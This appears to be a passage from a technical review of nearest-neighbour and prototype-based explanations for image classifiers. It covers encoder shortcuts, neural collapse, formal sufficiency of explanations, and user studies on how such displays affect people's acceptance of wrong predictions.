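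The objection applies to prototype networks too, because they also compare embeddings from an opaque encoder. ProtoPNet shows a pair of image parts, which narrows down what may have matched, while a kNN readout shows whole examples that may resemble each other in many ways. But a person shown ten neighbours can look for what they have in common. Most experiments on this question used prototype networks, so we have to check whether each result depends on the prototypes or only on the encoder.

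### Invisible noise and image compression

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if two image patches have similar embeddings exactly when they look similar to a person. They trained ProtoPNets with three encoders on the photographs of 200 bird species and found that neither kind of similarity guaranteed the other.

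One experiment altered correctly classified photographs in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. The pixel changes were chosen to lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. The network still predicted the right species, but the head prototype now matched the stomach. Across 200 photographs, the method moved the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of cases with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

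Unlike this kind of noise, which has to be designed, image compression is common. In a second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed their training photographs into low-quality JPEG files, a difference that could arise if the photographs came from different sources. They then tested the networks on photographs compressed in the same way and on the uncompressed originals. The last two columns show results for a remedy in which every training photograph had a 50% chance of being compressed, regardless of species.

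| Encoder | Half the species compressed: same compression in test (%) | Half the species compressed: originals in test (%) | Random compression: half compressed in test (%) | Random compression: originals in test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.19 | 44.75 | 74.70 | 76.32 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.14 | 46.12 | 76.58 | 77.70 |
| VGG-19 | 81.08 | 49.60 | 74.59 | 76.30 |

The two versions of a photograph look almost the same to a person, but in the researchers' examples the similarity to the best prototype fell sharply without the compression. The loss of 31 to 36 points in accuracy comes entirely from the 100 compressed species, since the test photographs of the other species were identical in both tests. If the two halves were equally accurate to begin with, the networks correctly classified only about 9% to 18% of the uncompressed photographs of those species. Compression had raised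 accuracy by 3 to 5 points over normal training, presumably because the artefacts showed which half of the species a bird belonged to. Throughout, ProtoPNet's display showed plausible matches between parts of birds. Random compression nearly closed the accuracy gap and made the similarities more stable, though not completely.

Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test whole-example neighbours, but their compression result should carry over because the problem lies in the encoder. An encoder that had learned the artefacts would place compressed photographs close together, and a person looking at the neighbours would see only birds of the right species. Recordings from two hospitals with different equipment could cause the same problem. Each neighbour in a kNN readout is a stored case with a known origin, so its source is easy to check. If all ten neighbours of a recording come from the same hospital,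 the encoder may be picking up differences in equipment.

The noise result applies only partly to nearest-neighbour readouts. These compare whole images, so noise cannot make them locate a head in the wrong place. But if tiny changes can move a patch's embedding, they can probably also move an image's embedding towards different neighbours.

### What a match depends on

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, measured which visual properties a prototype match depends on. They altered a photograph in one of five ways: shifting its hue, reducing its saturation or contrast, bending its shapes or smoothing its texture. The importance of property i for the match between image k and prototype j is the resulting drop in similarity at the same patch:

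$$\phi_{i,j,k} = g_{j,k} - \hat{g}_{i,j,k}$$

Here g is the similarity before the change and ĝ is the similarity after it. To compare the properties fairly, Nauta and colleagues set the strength of each alteration so that all five moved the embeddings by the same average distance. They also computed an overall score for each prototype by averaging over the training images, weighted by g so that images without the relevant part hardly counted.

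They applied this to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes. Saturation and contrast had a moderate influence throughout, while hue, shape and texture mattered a lot for some prototypes and very little for others. The scores often agreed with what a person would guess from the picture, but some prototypes were misleading. For one that showed webbed red feet, hue mattered most, and its best matches from other species were red feet, although a person would probably expect other webbed feet. Another showed a red eye but matched black-eyed birds, because it depended on the dark and light stripes around the eye.

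Nauta and colleagues say the overall scores don't differ significantly between training and test images, but their t-test p-values are tiny, which would normally indicate a significant difference. The individual examples are more convincing, because readers can check them against the matching photographs.

This method works for any similarity score, so one could apply it to a kNN readout. Each alteration gives the query a new embedding, which one can compare with the whole case bank again. This could show, for example, that a blue car keeps the same neighbours when recoloured red but loses them when its outline is bent. Overall scores are less useful here than for prototypes, since nobody would read them for every example in a large case bank.

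Later work found a more basic problem with ProtoPNet's display. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5% of values, as if each cell described only the part of the image at the same position. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) reports that in most of the encoders used for these networks, every cell depends on every pixel. Even in VGG-19, whose cells depend on the least of the image, the average is about 70%. A box around a bird's head therefore doesn't establish that the head produced the match. The paper introduces PixPNet, which limits how much of the image each cell can depend on and has accuracy competitive with that of other prototype networks. Showing whole training examples as neighbours also avoids the problem, provided that no parts of them are highlighted.

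### Neighbours from every layer

Which images have similar embeddings also changes from layer to layer. Dong and colleagues trained separate ResNet-18s on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They froze each network and ran a kNN readout with cosine similarity on the output of each of its 20 convolutional layers. They call the method EBE-DNN (example-based explanations from deep neural networks).

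For a picture of a blue car on a white background, the early layers retrieved other blue-and-white pictures, largely regardless of shape. Middle layers, such as 7, 9 and 14, retrieved cars with a similar bonnet, similarly placed headlights and visible tyres. In layers 18 to 20, the nearest examples still resembled the car, but some further down the list shared little with it except being vehicles with wheels.

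Dong and colleagues took their two main illustrations from layer 14. Six of the blue car's ten neighbours were also blue, and most showed the front of a car from a similar angle. For a cat, most of the ten neighbours had white fur around the mouth or chest, and all had triangular ears. The researchers conclude that the network relies on these properties. The fur is some evidence for this, but the ears are not, because any ten cats would have triangular ears. As the red feet and the striped eye show, the property people notice may not be the one that produced the match. Testing the conclusion would require altering the fur or the car's colour and searching again.

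On CIFAR-10, the kNN readout was about as accurate as the full network when it used layer 16 or 19. Dong and colleagues don't list layer 14 among the layers that match the network, and accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15, where the neighbours came from several classes. The evidence that neighbours look convincing therefore comes from a different layer than the evidence that they preserve accuracy. Layer 14 may have been only slightly less accurate, in which case the loss might well be worth accepting. But the illustrations don't show that the readout can give readable neighbours on CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

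The other two datasets show no such conflict. The middle layers gave the highest accuracy on both, and the kNN readout often beat the network itself. But both datasets contain centred objects on plain backgrounds, so similarity in shape largely determines the class. On all three datasets, the choice of layer affected accuracy much more than the choice of k.

The drop at layer 15 probably has more to do with the network's design than with depth. In a standard ResNet-18, layer 15 is the second convolution of a residual block. Its output is only a correction, which the network adds to the block's input before passing the sum on. Layers 14, 16 and 19 are each the first convolution of a block. The linear head receives an embedding computed after the last of these additions, so that embedding is not among the 20 that Dong and colleagues tested. Anyone repeating the experiment should also test the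 sums, and should choose the layer on separate validation images, because Dong and colleagues compared layers on the test set.

### Neural collapse

A deep layer can lose the differences between examples of a class because the classifier doesn't need them. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues long after a network classifies practically every training image correctly. They trained 480 models, covering three types of network and seven image datasets, and found four tendencies that they named *neural collapse*:

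1. The embeddings of each class converge to a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. For C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes.
3. The weights of the linear head line up with the class means.
4. The linear head comes to predict the class with the nearest mean.

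If collapse were complete, a kNN readout would lose no accuracy compared with the linear head. Every training example would lie at its class mean, so the nearest examples would belong to the class with the nearest mean, which is the class the linear head predicts. But all examples of that class would be equally near, so the readout could show any ten of them, and the choice would carry no information about the input.

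Incomplete collapse has a milder effect. Suppose one class has its mean at (10, 0), another at (0, 10), and the query is at (8, 1). Two training examples of the first class, at (10, 1) and (10, −1), are at distances of 2.00 and 2.83 from the query. If the variation within the class shrinks a hundredfold, the examples move to (10, 0.01) and (10, −0.01), and their distances become 2.232 and 2.241. The other class is still about 12 away, so the prediction is as safe as before. The same example is still nearest, but the distances now differ by only 0.009, so a different random seed in training could easily reverse the order.

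This puts accuracy and readability in tension. The silhouette score, which predicted kNN accuracy well on Agrawal and colleagues' satellite images, reaches its maximum of 1 when each class collapses to a single point. A moderately clustered embedding may therefore be better for explanation than a perfectly clustered one.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that collapse often occurs on the training examples but not on test examples. They measured it with a ratio of the variation within classes to the variation between them:

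$$\frac{\text{mean of } \|z_i - \mu_{y_i}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|\mu_c - \mu\|^2}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the mean of class c and μ is the average of the class means. The finding is a problem for a kNN readout because its case bank normally consists of training examples, which have lost much of their individual position, while a new input keeps its own. A bank of labelled examples that the encoder never trained on should avoid this, but those examples would have to be held back from training.

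Hui and colleagues also found that embeddings with more collapse can be less useful for other tasks, which suggests that the lost variation contained useful information. They give preliminary evidence of some collapse in earlier layers too, so using embeddings from an earlier layer may not restore all the lost variation. But embeddings collapsed less with larger training sets, which helps when the case bank is large.

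In practice, collapse is often far from complete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the variation within classes was about a ten-thousandth of the variation between classes on MNIST, but exceeded it on a reduced version of ImageNet. Its own experiments did not show full collapse either. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse on two image datasets and two text datasets within the usual number of training steps. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that collapse also depends on the training algorithm.

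Interchangeable neighbours are therefore mainly a risk with easy datasets and very long training. One can compute the ratio above from the case bank before using its neighbours as explanations. Dong and colleagues didn't report this ratio, so it is unclear how much of the change they saw in the deepest layers was due to collapse.

### Marking the parts that match

One reply to the objection is to show which features two examples have in common. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *This part looks alike this*, do this for tables of data, where a case may have dozens of columns. They start from a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, and find the prototype nearest to the case. Then they use SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among the input features, to score every feature's importance in both. With $\phi_l(x)$ for the score of feature l in the case and $\phi_l(p)$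 for its score in the prototype, the feature's weight is:

$$w_l = \frac{\phi_l(x)^2}{\sum_m \phi_m(x)^2} \cdot \frac{\phi_l(p)^2}{\sum_m \phi_m(p)^2}$$

The method marks every feature whose weight is above the average, so a feature has to matter in both predictions.

Karolczak and Stefanowski's method can mark a feature as shared even when its values differ between the two cases. In one of their examples from a diabetes dataset, it marks glucose, although the patient has a value of 100 and the prototype 152. Squaring the scores also removes their signs, so the method could mark a feature that pushed one prediction towards diabetes and the other away from it. The marks show where to look, but it would be a mistake to read them as the reason for the match. Karolczak and Stefanowski write that their approach improves users' comprehension, but they did not test it with users and leave this to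 future research.

For images, a kNN readout allows a more direct breakdown if the encoder's embedding is the average of its patch vectors, as in ResNet-50. Let $u_a$ be the P patch vectors of the input and $v_b$ those of a neighbour. The product in the numerator of the cosine similarity is then an average over all pairs of patches:

$$z \cdot z_i = \frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{a=1}^{P}\sum_{b=1}^{P} u_a \cdot v_b$$

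Two images with 49 patches each form 2,401 patch pairs, and one can highlight the pairs that contribute most to their similarity. These contributions are exact, unlike SHAP scores taken from another model. The channel weights of Tang and colleagues do something similar for brain recordings. But the highlights may be misplaced, as Carmichael and colleagues found, because each patch vector may depend on the whole image. Even a correctly placed highlight shows only where two images match. A test like that of Nauta and colleagues is still needed to tell whether they match in colour or in shape.

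### How many similarities guarantee a prediction

Formal methods take a different approach and look for a set of facts that is enough to guarantee the prediction. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has five prototypes and distinguishes two kinds of penguin:

| Prototype | Similarity to the input | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
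|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. A display of only the best match would explain this prediction by the royal's beak. If the similarities to the emperor's beak and neck patch were 6 and 7, the emperor would win by 137 to 115, but the display would still show the royal's beak, because its similarity of 8 would still be the highest.

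Adding the second-best match, the neck patch with a similarity of 3, makes the prediction certain. All the remaining similarities must now lie between 0 and 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor's beak and the back and belly are at 3 and the royal's crest is at 0, and the royal still wins by 95 to 81. The added match is evidence for the emperor, and it helps to guarantee the opposite prediction only because it limits every similarity ranked below it. A sufficient list can therefore include evidence against the prediction, so it is not quite a list of reasons for it.

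Soria and colleagues computed how many matches such a list needs in real ProtoPNets, which started with ten prototypes per class:

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Matches needed, correct predictions | Matches needed, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 | – |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Cats and dogs (37 breeds) | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
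| Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

On average, the usual ten matches are enough only for handwritten digits. Soria and colleagues also tried to shorten the lists by using the known distances between prototypes to limit the unknown similarities. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average from 41.4 matches to 8.7 pairs of patch and prototype, but on birds the explanations needed more than 10,000 pairs. They accept that people can't use explanations this long and present this as a finding about prototype networks, which seems fair. Wrong predictions have longer lists, so a long list might serve as a warning sign.

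A kNN readout does much better on this measure because 11 matching labels among 20 neighbours are enough to decide a majority vote, for both birds and digits. But the labels don't explain why those neighbours are close to the input.

### Sufficient pixels

Barceló and colleagues address this gap by looking for the input features that determine a kNN prediction. A set of features is a *sufficient reason* if every input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction. A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed input that gets a different prediction, and the most useful one is the closest to the original.

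One example uses black-and-white images of handwritten 4s and 9s and a readout with k = 1. The readout classifies a test image as a 4 because its nearest neighbour is a 4, but a person learns little from seeing that neighbour. The closest counterfactual changes 13 of the image's 784 pixels, which makes the nearest neighbour a 9. These pixels mark the structural differences that decided between the two classes, so they come much closer to explaining the classification than the neighbour does.

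The difficulty of computing such explanations depends on the distance and on k. Barceló and colleagues proved that with Euclidean distance and a fixed k, one can find the closest counterfactual, check whether a given set of features is sufficient, and find a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped, all in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Finding the *smallest* sufficient set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time on every input. If the features are only 0 or 1 and the distance is the number of features that differ, finding the closest counterfactual is also NP-hard, and checking whether a set is sufficient becomes hard once k is 3 or more. These hardness results describe worst cases. For k = 1, the researchers' programs took less than two minutes on a laptop for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands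 of examples.

These results apply to kNN on the original features, such as pixels or the columns of a medical table. With a neural encoder, the distance is computed on the coordinates of the embedding. A sufficient set of coordinates can still be computed, but a list such as "coordinates 3, 17 and 29" means nothing to a person. Searching for the closest counterfactual in pixels would require working back through the encoder, which the proofs don't cover. The counterfactual might also be useless as an explanation. Hoffmann and colleagues added noise that moved a prototype match from head to stomach without visibly changing the image, so the smallest change that turns a 4 into a 9 for a neural encoder may leave an image that still looks like a 4 to people.

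## Whether neighbours help people judge a prediction

Suppose a kNN readout labels a photograph of an elegant tern "Caspian tern" and shows five Caspian terns from its case bank. Most people will see five white birds much like the one in the photograph. The search picks images for their similarity to the input, so a wrong prediction usually comes with convincing lookalikes. These neighbours can lead people to accept an error even when they faithfully explain the prediction.

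### The accept-or-reject test

Researchers usually study this with a simple task. A participant sees an input, the predicted label and an explanation, then accepts or rejects the label. Half the labels are typically wrong. If A is the share of right labels that people accept and R the share of wrong labels that they reject, their accuracy is:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{A + R}{2}$$

Someone who accepts every label accepts all the correct ones (A = 100%) and rejects none of the wrong ones (R = 0), and has an accuracy of 50%. Accepting wrong labels is called *over-reliance*, and its rate is 1 − R. According to the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), example-based explanations often increase people's reliance on predictions, even when the predictions are wrong.

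Both shares also depend on how willing people are to reject anything at all. Psychologists separate this willingness from the ability to tell right from wrong with a measure called d′. It assumes that every label arouses some suspicion, that wrong labels arouse more on average, and that people reject a label when their suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong labels, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is:

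$$d' = z(R) - z(1 - A)$$

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A group with a d′ of 1 might accept 93% of right labels and reject 31% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 62%. If the same group became warier, it might accept 84% of right labels and reject 50% of wrong ones, which would raise its accuracy to 67% even though it was no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

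### Re-ranking neighbours by their patches

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, used this kind of test to compare nearest training examples with heatmaps of important pixels. The heatmaps were no more effective than the examples. Those examples came from a search alongside an ordinary classifier, so they had no influence on its predictions. In their 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues tested a true kNN readout, the ResNet-50 version that was almost as accurate as the network's own linear head. They also built two variants that choose neighbours by comparing parts of images:

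1. The ordinary kNN search finds the 50 training images most similar to the input.
2. The encoder divides each image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, and the method matches patches of the input with patches of each candidate.
3. Each candidate gets a score from its five best pairs of patches.
4. The 20 candidates with the best scores vote on the label.

The first variant, EMD-Corr, matches patches with the earth mover's distance. Each patch has an importance weight, and the method looks for the cheapest way to move the weights of one image onto those of the other:

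$$\min_{f \ge 0} \sum_{i=1}^{49}\sum_{j=1}^{49} d_{ij}\, f_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between patch i of the input and patch j of the candidate, and $f_{ij}$ is the weight moved between them. The five pairs with the largest $f_{ij}$ determine the score. The second variant, CHM-Corr, uses a separate neural network to match each patch of the input to a patch of the candidate. It ignores patches that seem unimportant and adds up the cosine similarities of the five best remaining pairs.

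In both variants, the votes of training images still determine the label, and the display can mark the patches that led to those images being selected. Accuracy changed little. On birds, EMD-Corr scored 84.98% and CHM-Corr 83.27%, against 85.46% for plain kNN. On ImageNet, all three were within about half a point of each other. The larger drawback was speed. An efficient kNN search classified 1,000 bird photographs in about ten seconds, while re-ranking took an additional 32 minutes for EMD-Corr and 115 minutes for CHM-Corr.

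The patches that help the classifier may differ from those a birdwatcher would choose. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of CHM-Corr that compared only five body parts from bird identification guides, such as the beak and tail. Its accuracy fell to 81.54%, and using 15 parts raised it only to 82.27%. The automatically chosen patches sometimes include background.

### What the displays did to people's judgments

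Nguyen and colleagues recruited participants online and kept only those who made no mistakes on a short qualifying test. After removing six near-random results, they had 354 participants for ImageNet and 355 for birds, about 60 for each type of display. Each participant judged 30 images. Everyone saw the predicted label and a confidence score, as well as a few sample photographs of the predicted class before each image. The groups with explanations also saw up to five neighbours. For the two re-ranking methods, some groups saw boxes around the matching patches and others saw the same neighbours without boxes.

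The table gives the results for birds. Some of the shares are calculated from each group's accuracy and overall acceptance rate, given equal numbers of right and wrong labels, and d′ is calculated from the shares.

| Display | Right labels accepted (%) | Wrong labels rejected (%) | Accuracy (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 89.9 | 41.2 | 65.5 | 1.05 |
| kNN neighbours | 96.3 | 33.2 | 64.8 | 1.35 |
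| EMD-Corr neighbours, no boxes | 92.9 | 35.4 | 64.1 | 1.09 |
| EMD-Corr neighbours with boxes | 84.9 | 50.3 | 67.6 | 1.04 |
| CHM-Corr neighbours, no boxes | 92.7 | 38.8 | 65.7 | 1.17 |
| CHM-Corr neighbours with boxes | 86.0 | 53.5 | 69.7 | 1.17 |

People who saw the kNN readout's neighbours accepted two thirds of its wrong labels, the highest rate of over-reliance in the table. In one case, both kNN and CHM-Corr mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the kNN neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected it.

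However, the kNN group accepted nearly all the right labels and had the highest d′, so its low rejection rate seems to reflect greater trust in the labels rather than more difficulty in telling right from wrong. The comparison with the no-explanation condition is rough because the images, errors and confidence scores differed between classifiers. The kNN confidence score was the share of the 20 votes, which may have been a better guide to whether a label was right than ResNet-50's softmax probability.

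On ImageNet, where most classes are familiar objects, explanations did not help. People judged 81.6% of predictions correctly with no explanation and 75.8% with kNN neighbours. Going by the published acceptance rates, they rejected about 71% of ResNet-50's wrong labels and about 56% of the kNN readout's. The corresponding d′ values, 1.96 and 1.84, are close, so here too most of the difference may come from how willing people were to reject a label.

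The effect of the boxes is easier to isolate because the neighbours and predictions were the same with and without them. On birds, the boxes raised people's accuracy by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 for CHM-Corr. On ImageNet they made no significant difference. The boxes did help people reject errors on birds, as Nguyen and colleagues conclude, but people also rejected more correct labels and d′ hardly changed, so the boxes seem mainly to have made people warier. One plausible reason, which the researchers suggest, is that a box on an uninformative patch of background makes the prediction look less credible.

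Whether extra wariness is useful depends on how common errors are. Suppose a classifier labels 850 of 1,000 birds correctly. At the rates in the table, people who see kNN neighbours would reject 50 of the 150 wrong labels and 32 of the 850 right ones. With CHM-Corr's boxes, they would reject 80 wrong labels and 119 right ones. They would therefore catch 30 more errors with the boxes but reject 87 more right labels, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong label is at least about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. In practice, people who knew that errors were rare would probably reject fewer labels with either display.

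Nguyen and colleagues also considered having people judge only the uncertain predictions. On birds, they accepted the kNN readout's label automatically if it had at least nine of the 20 votes. This covered 91.15% of the images, and 90.13% of those labels were right. People who saw the neighbours judged the remaining labels correctly only 50.85% of the time. The published accuracies imply that about 62% of these uncertain labels were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have been right more often than people were.

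Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…*, tested whether people judge predictions better when they can manipulate the display. With the interactive display, participants could choose which patches CHM-Corr compared and see how its prediction changed. The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about birds. Their accuracy was 73.57% with the interactive display and 72.68% with the static one, a difference that was not statistically significant. They rejected about 60% of wrong labels with either display.

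Some of the interactions probably misled participants. When the model's original label was wrong, participants rejected it only 52.55% of the time if the prediction stayed the same after they chose new patches, compared with 65.43% if it changed to the right species. A wrong label may look more trustworthy if it doesn't change after a check, even though the check used the same encoder and case bank.

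### Showing the rival classes

All of these displays leave out examples from the competing classes. The kNN display in the 2022 study showed only neighbours from the winning class, even when other classes had received many of the 20 votes. People could tell from the confidence score that some neighbours belonged to other species, but not which species.

In *PCNN* (probable-class nearest neighbours), Nguyen and colleagues instead showed one neighbour from each of the five most likely classes. Their model reranks an ordinary classifier's predictions rather than using a kNN readout. It finds the nearest training image in each of the classifier's ten most probable classes, and a second network, the comparator, estimates how likely each image is to belong to the same class as the input. The model multiplies this estimate by the classifier's probability for that class and picks the class with the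 highest product. For example, if the classifier gives "Caspian tern" 0.5 and "elegant tern" 0.4, and the comparator gives their nearest images 0.3 and 0.9, the products are 0.15 and 0.36, so the prediction changes to "elegant tern".

To train the comparator on difficult pairs, the researchers paired each training photograph with its ten nearest images of the same class and with the nearest image from each of the most probable wrong classes. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the model's accuracy on birds fell from 88.59% to 86.55%, presumably because random pairs of species are too easy to tell apart.

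Sixty people without special knowledge of birds took part in the accept-or-reject test. One group of 33 saw five neighbours from the predicted class, and the other 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five most likely classes.

| Neighbours shown | Right labels accepted (%) | Wrong labels rejected (%) | Accuracy (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted class | 90.99 | 22.28 | 54.55 | 0.58 |
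| One from each of five classes | 79.78 | 49.31 | 64.58 | 0.82 |

The ten-point gain is probably a little too large, since it would be about eight points with equal numbers of right and wrong labels. With that mix, the first group's shares would give an accuracy of 56.6%, so this group apparently judged more wrong labels than right ones. Unlike the boxes, the rival classes raised d′ as well as the rejection rate. This makes sense, because a person who sees an elegant tern next to a Caspian tern can look for the difference. With only 60 participants, the improvement in d′ is uncertain.

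Nguyen and colleagues motivate this display by saying that people in the 2022 study accepted 81.5% of wrong bird labels. But 81.5% is the kNN group's acceptance rate for all labels, right and wrong. The rate for wrong labels alone was 66.8%, which is still high enough to support their argument.

A kNN readout could easily adopt this display. If 12 neighbours are Caspian terns and eight are elegant terns, showing some of each would also represent the vote more accurately than showing five Caspian terns. When the vote is unanimous, finding the nearest examples of other classes would require an extra search, and the display should label those examples as not having counted in the vote.

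*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses language models as stand-ins for participants in such studies. One of its prompts describes a census record, a prediction and the two nearest training records, along with each neighbour's true label and the label the classifier predicts for it. If the classifier gets a very similar record wrong, that is a good reason to doubt its prediction for the new one. Only tests with people can show whether they would use this information well.

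### Familiar and unfamiliar symbols

The bird studies suggest that neighbours are a poor safeguard for people who don't know the subject. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) tested familiarity more directly. Its 96 participants, all English speakers, saw handwritten Arabic numerals and handwritten numerals from Kannada, a language of southern India. A convolutional network made the predictions and a separate search supplied three neighbours for each, so this was a twin system, not a kNN readout. Participants rated the correctness of each label on a five-point scale.

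Participants identified 77% of the network's errors on Arabic numerals but only 43% on Kannada numerals. They had much less trouble with correct labels, identifying 90% as correct even for Kannada. The average rating of a wrong label was 2.15 for Arabic numerals and 3.15 for Kannada, just above the middle of the scale. Yet participants rated the neighbours slightly more helpful for errors on Kannada numerals (3.71 against 3.49), so how helpful people find an explanation is a poor measure of whether it helps them find mistakes.

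Everyone in this study saw neighbours, so the results can't show whether seeing them did any harm. An earlier experiment by Kenny and others, which Ford and Keane summarise, included a group that saw none. When judging Arabic numerals, people who saw neighbours rated wrong labels as more correct than the other group did, though they still recognised the labels as wrong. Knowing the subject seems to limit over-reliance on neighbours but not remove it.

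To help with unfamiliar symbols, Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, chose examples that are typical of the predicted class. For each class c they computed a typical image $P_c$, in which every pixel has the median value across the training images of that class. Two standard methods for scoring feature importance supplied masks $M^i$, which mark the regions that matter most for the class. The display then shows the three training images N with the lowest value of:

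$$L(N) = \rho \sum_i \big\| M^i \odot (N - P_c) \big\|^2$$

The symbol ⊙ means that each mask keeps the pixels in its region and removes the rest, and ρ is a constant. The formula does not contain the input, so every image with the same predicted label gets the same three examples unless an earlier step narrows the candidates. This makes the examples more like prototypes than neighbours. The selected images were farther from the input than ordinary neighbours were (6.87 against 4.92 on average) and closer to the typical image (4.14 against 5.55).

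The study had 98 participants, who judged 36 Kannada numerals, half of them labelled wrongly. Those who saw typical examples gave wrong labels an average rating of 2.49, against 2.83 for those who saw ordinary neighbours. Ratings of right labels were almost identical, at 4.33 and 4.35, so the typical examples did not make people more suspicious of labels in general. People who saw typical examples also judged more labels correctly (0.70 against 0.65) and took less time per image, averaging 12.9 seconds against 15.7.

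This result weakens the case for replacing prototypes with neighbours. When the network mistakes an unusual 4 for a 6, the nearest 6s will also be unusual and make the error look reasonable, whereas three typical 6s make it obvious. But both groups saw examples alongside a separate network, whose prediction did not depend on them. In a kNN readout, the neighbours decide the prediction, so typical examples could supplement them but could not replace them as an explanation of how it was made.

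### Predicting the model's output

People may also want to predict what a model will do, whether or not it is right. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as related to baseball. The classifier was a random forest that took a convolutional network's features as input. In the second and third blocks of 20 photographs, one group also saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours, chosen from a two-dimensional map of those features.

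By the third block, people who were shown neighbours predicted 14.3 of the 20 outputs correctly, against 12.8 for people who weren't. The difference is statistically significant, but the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs, so a person could score 14 by recognising baseball perfectly and assuming that the classifier always did too. The neighbours improved predictions most when their classes matched the classifier's output and made them worse when they didn't. If a kNN readout displayed all its voters, people could read the output directly from the labels.

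The neighbours also changed people's own answers. Before each prediction, participants said whether they themselves thought the photograph was about baseball. The group shown neighbours was right 98.9% of the time in the first block, before any neighbours appeared, but only 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. The other group stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, accuracy was 99% without neighbours and 56% with them. Glasgow and colleagues had deliberately chosen many photographs with neighbours of the other class, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The effect is still a serious concern for a physician who looks at similar recordings before making up their own mind. Asking for the physician's judgment first would be an easy precaution.

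*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) reports a similar test with learned prototypes. Participants saw the ten prototypes that best matched an image, with their relative similarities and class numbers, and guessed the predicted class. They were right 96.01% of the time for ProtoPNet and 92.86% for TesNet, but only 48.77% for ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes. The test used only images for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. Just 12% of ProtoPool's decisions met this condition, so even its low score comes from a small set of favourable cases.

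People can score highly on this task without understanding the pictures, because they can count the class numbers. When Davoodi and colleagues asked people whether a prototype and the matching part of an image showed the same concept, they said yes for only 40.41% of ProtoPNet's matches and 42.98% of TesNet's. People can therefore predict a network's output from its matches even when most of those matches make no sense to them.

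### Learned prototypes in an accept-or-reject test

People over-rely on prototype explanations as well as on whole-image neighbours. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested two prototype networks on the same collection of birds, with 50 online participants for each. For ProtoPNet, participants believed 73.2% of right predictions and 53.6% of wrong ones. For ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, they believed 66.0% and 62.8%, so they could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones.

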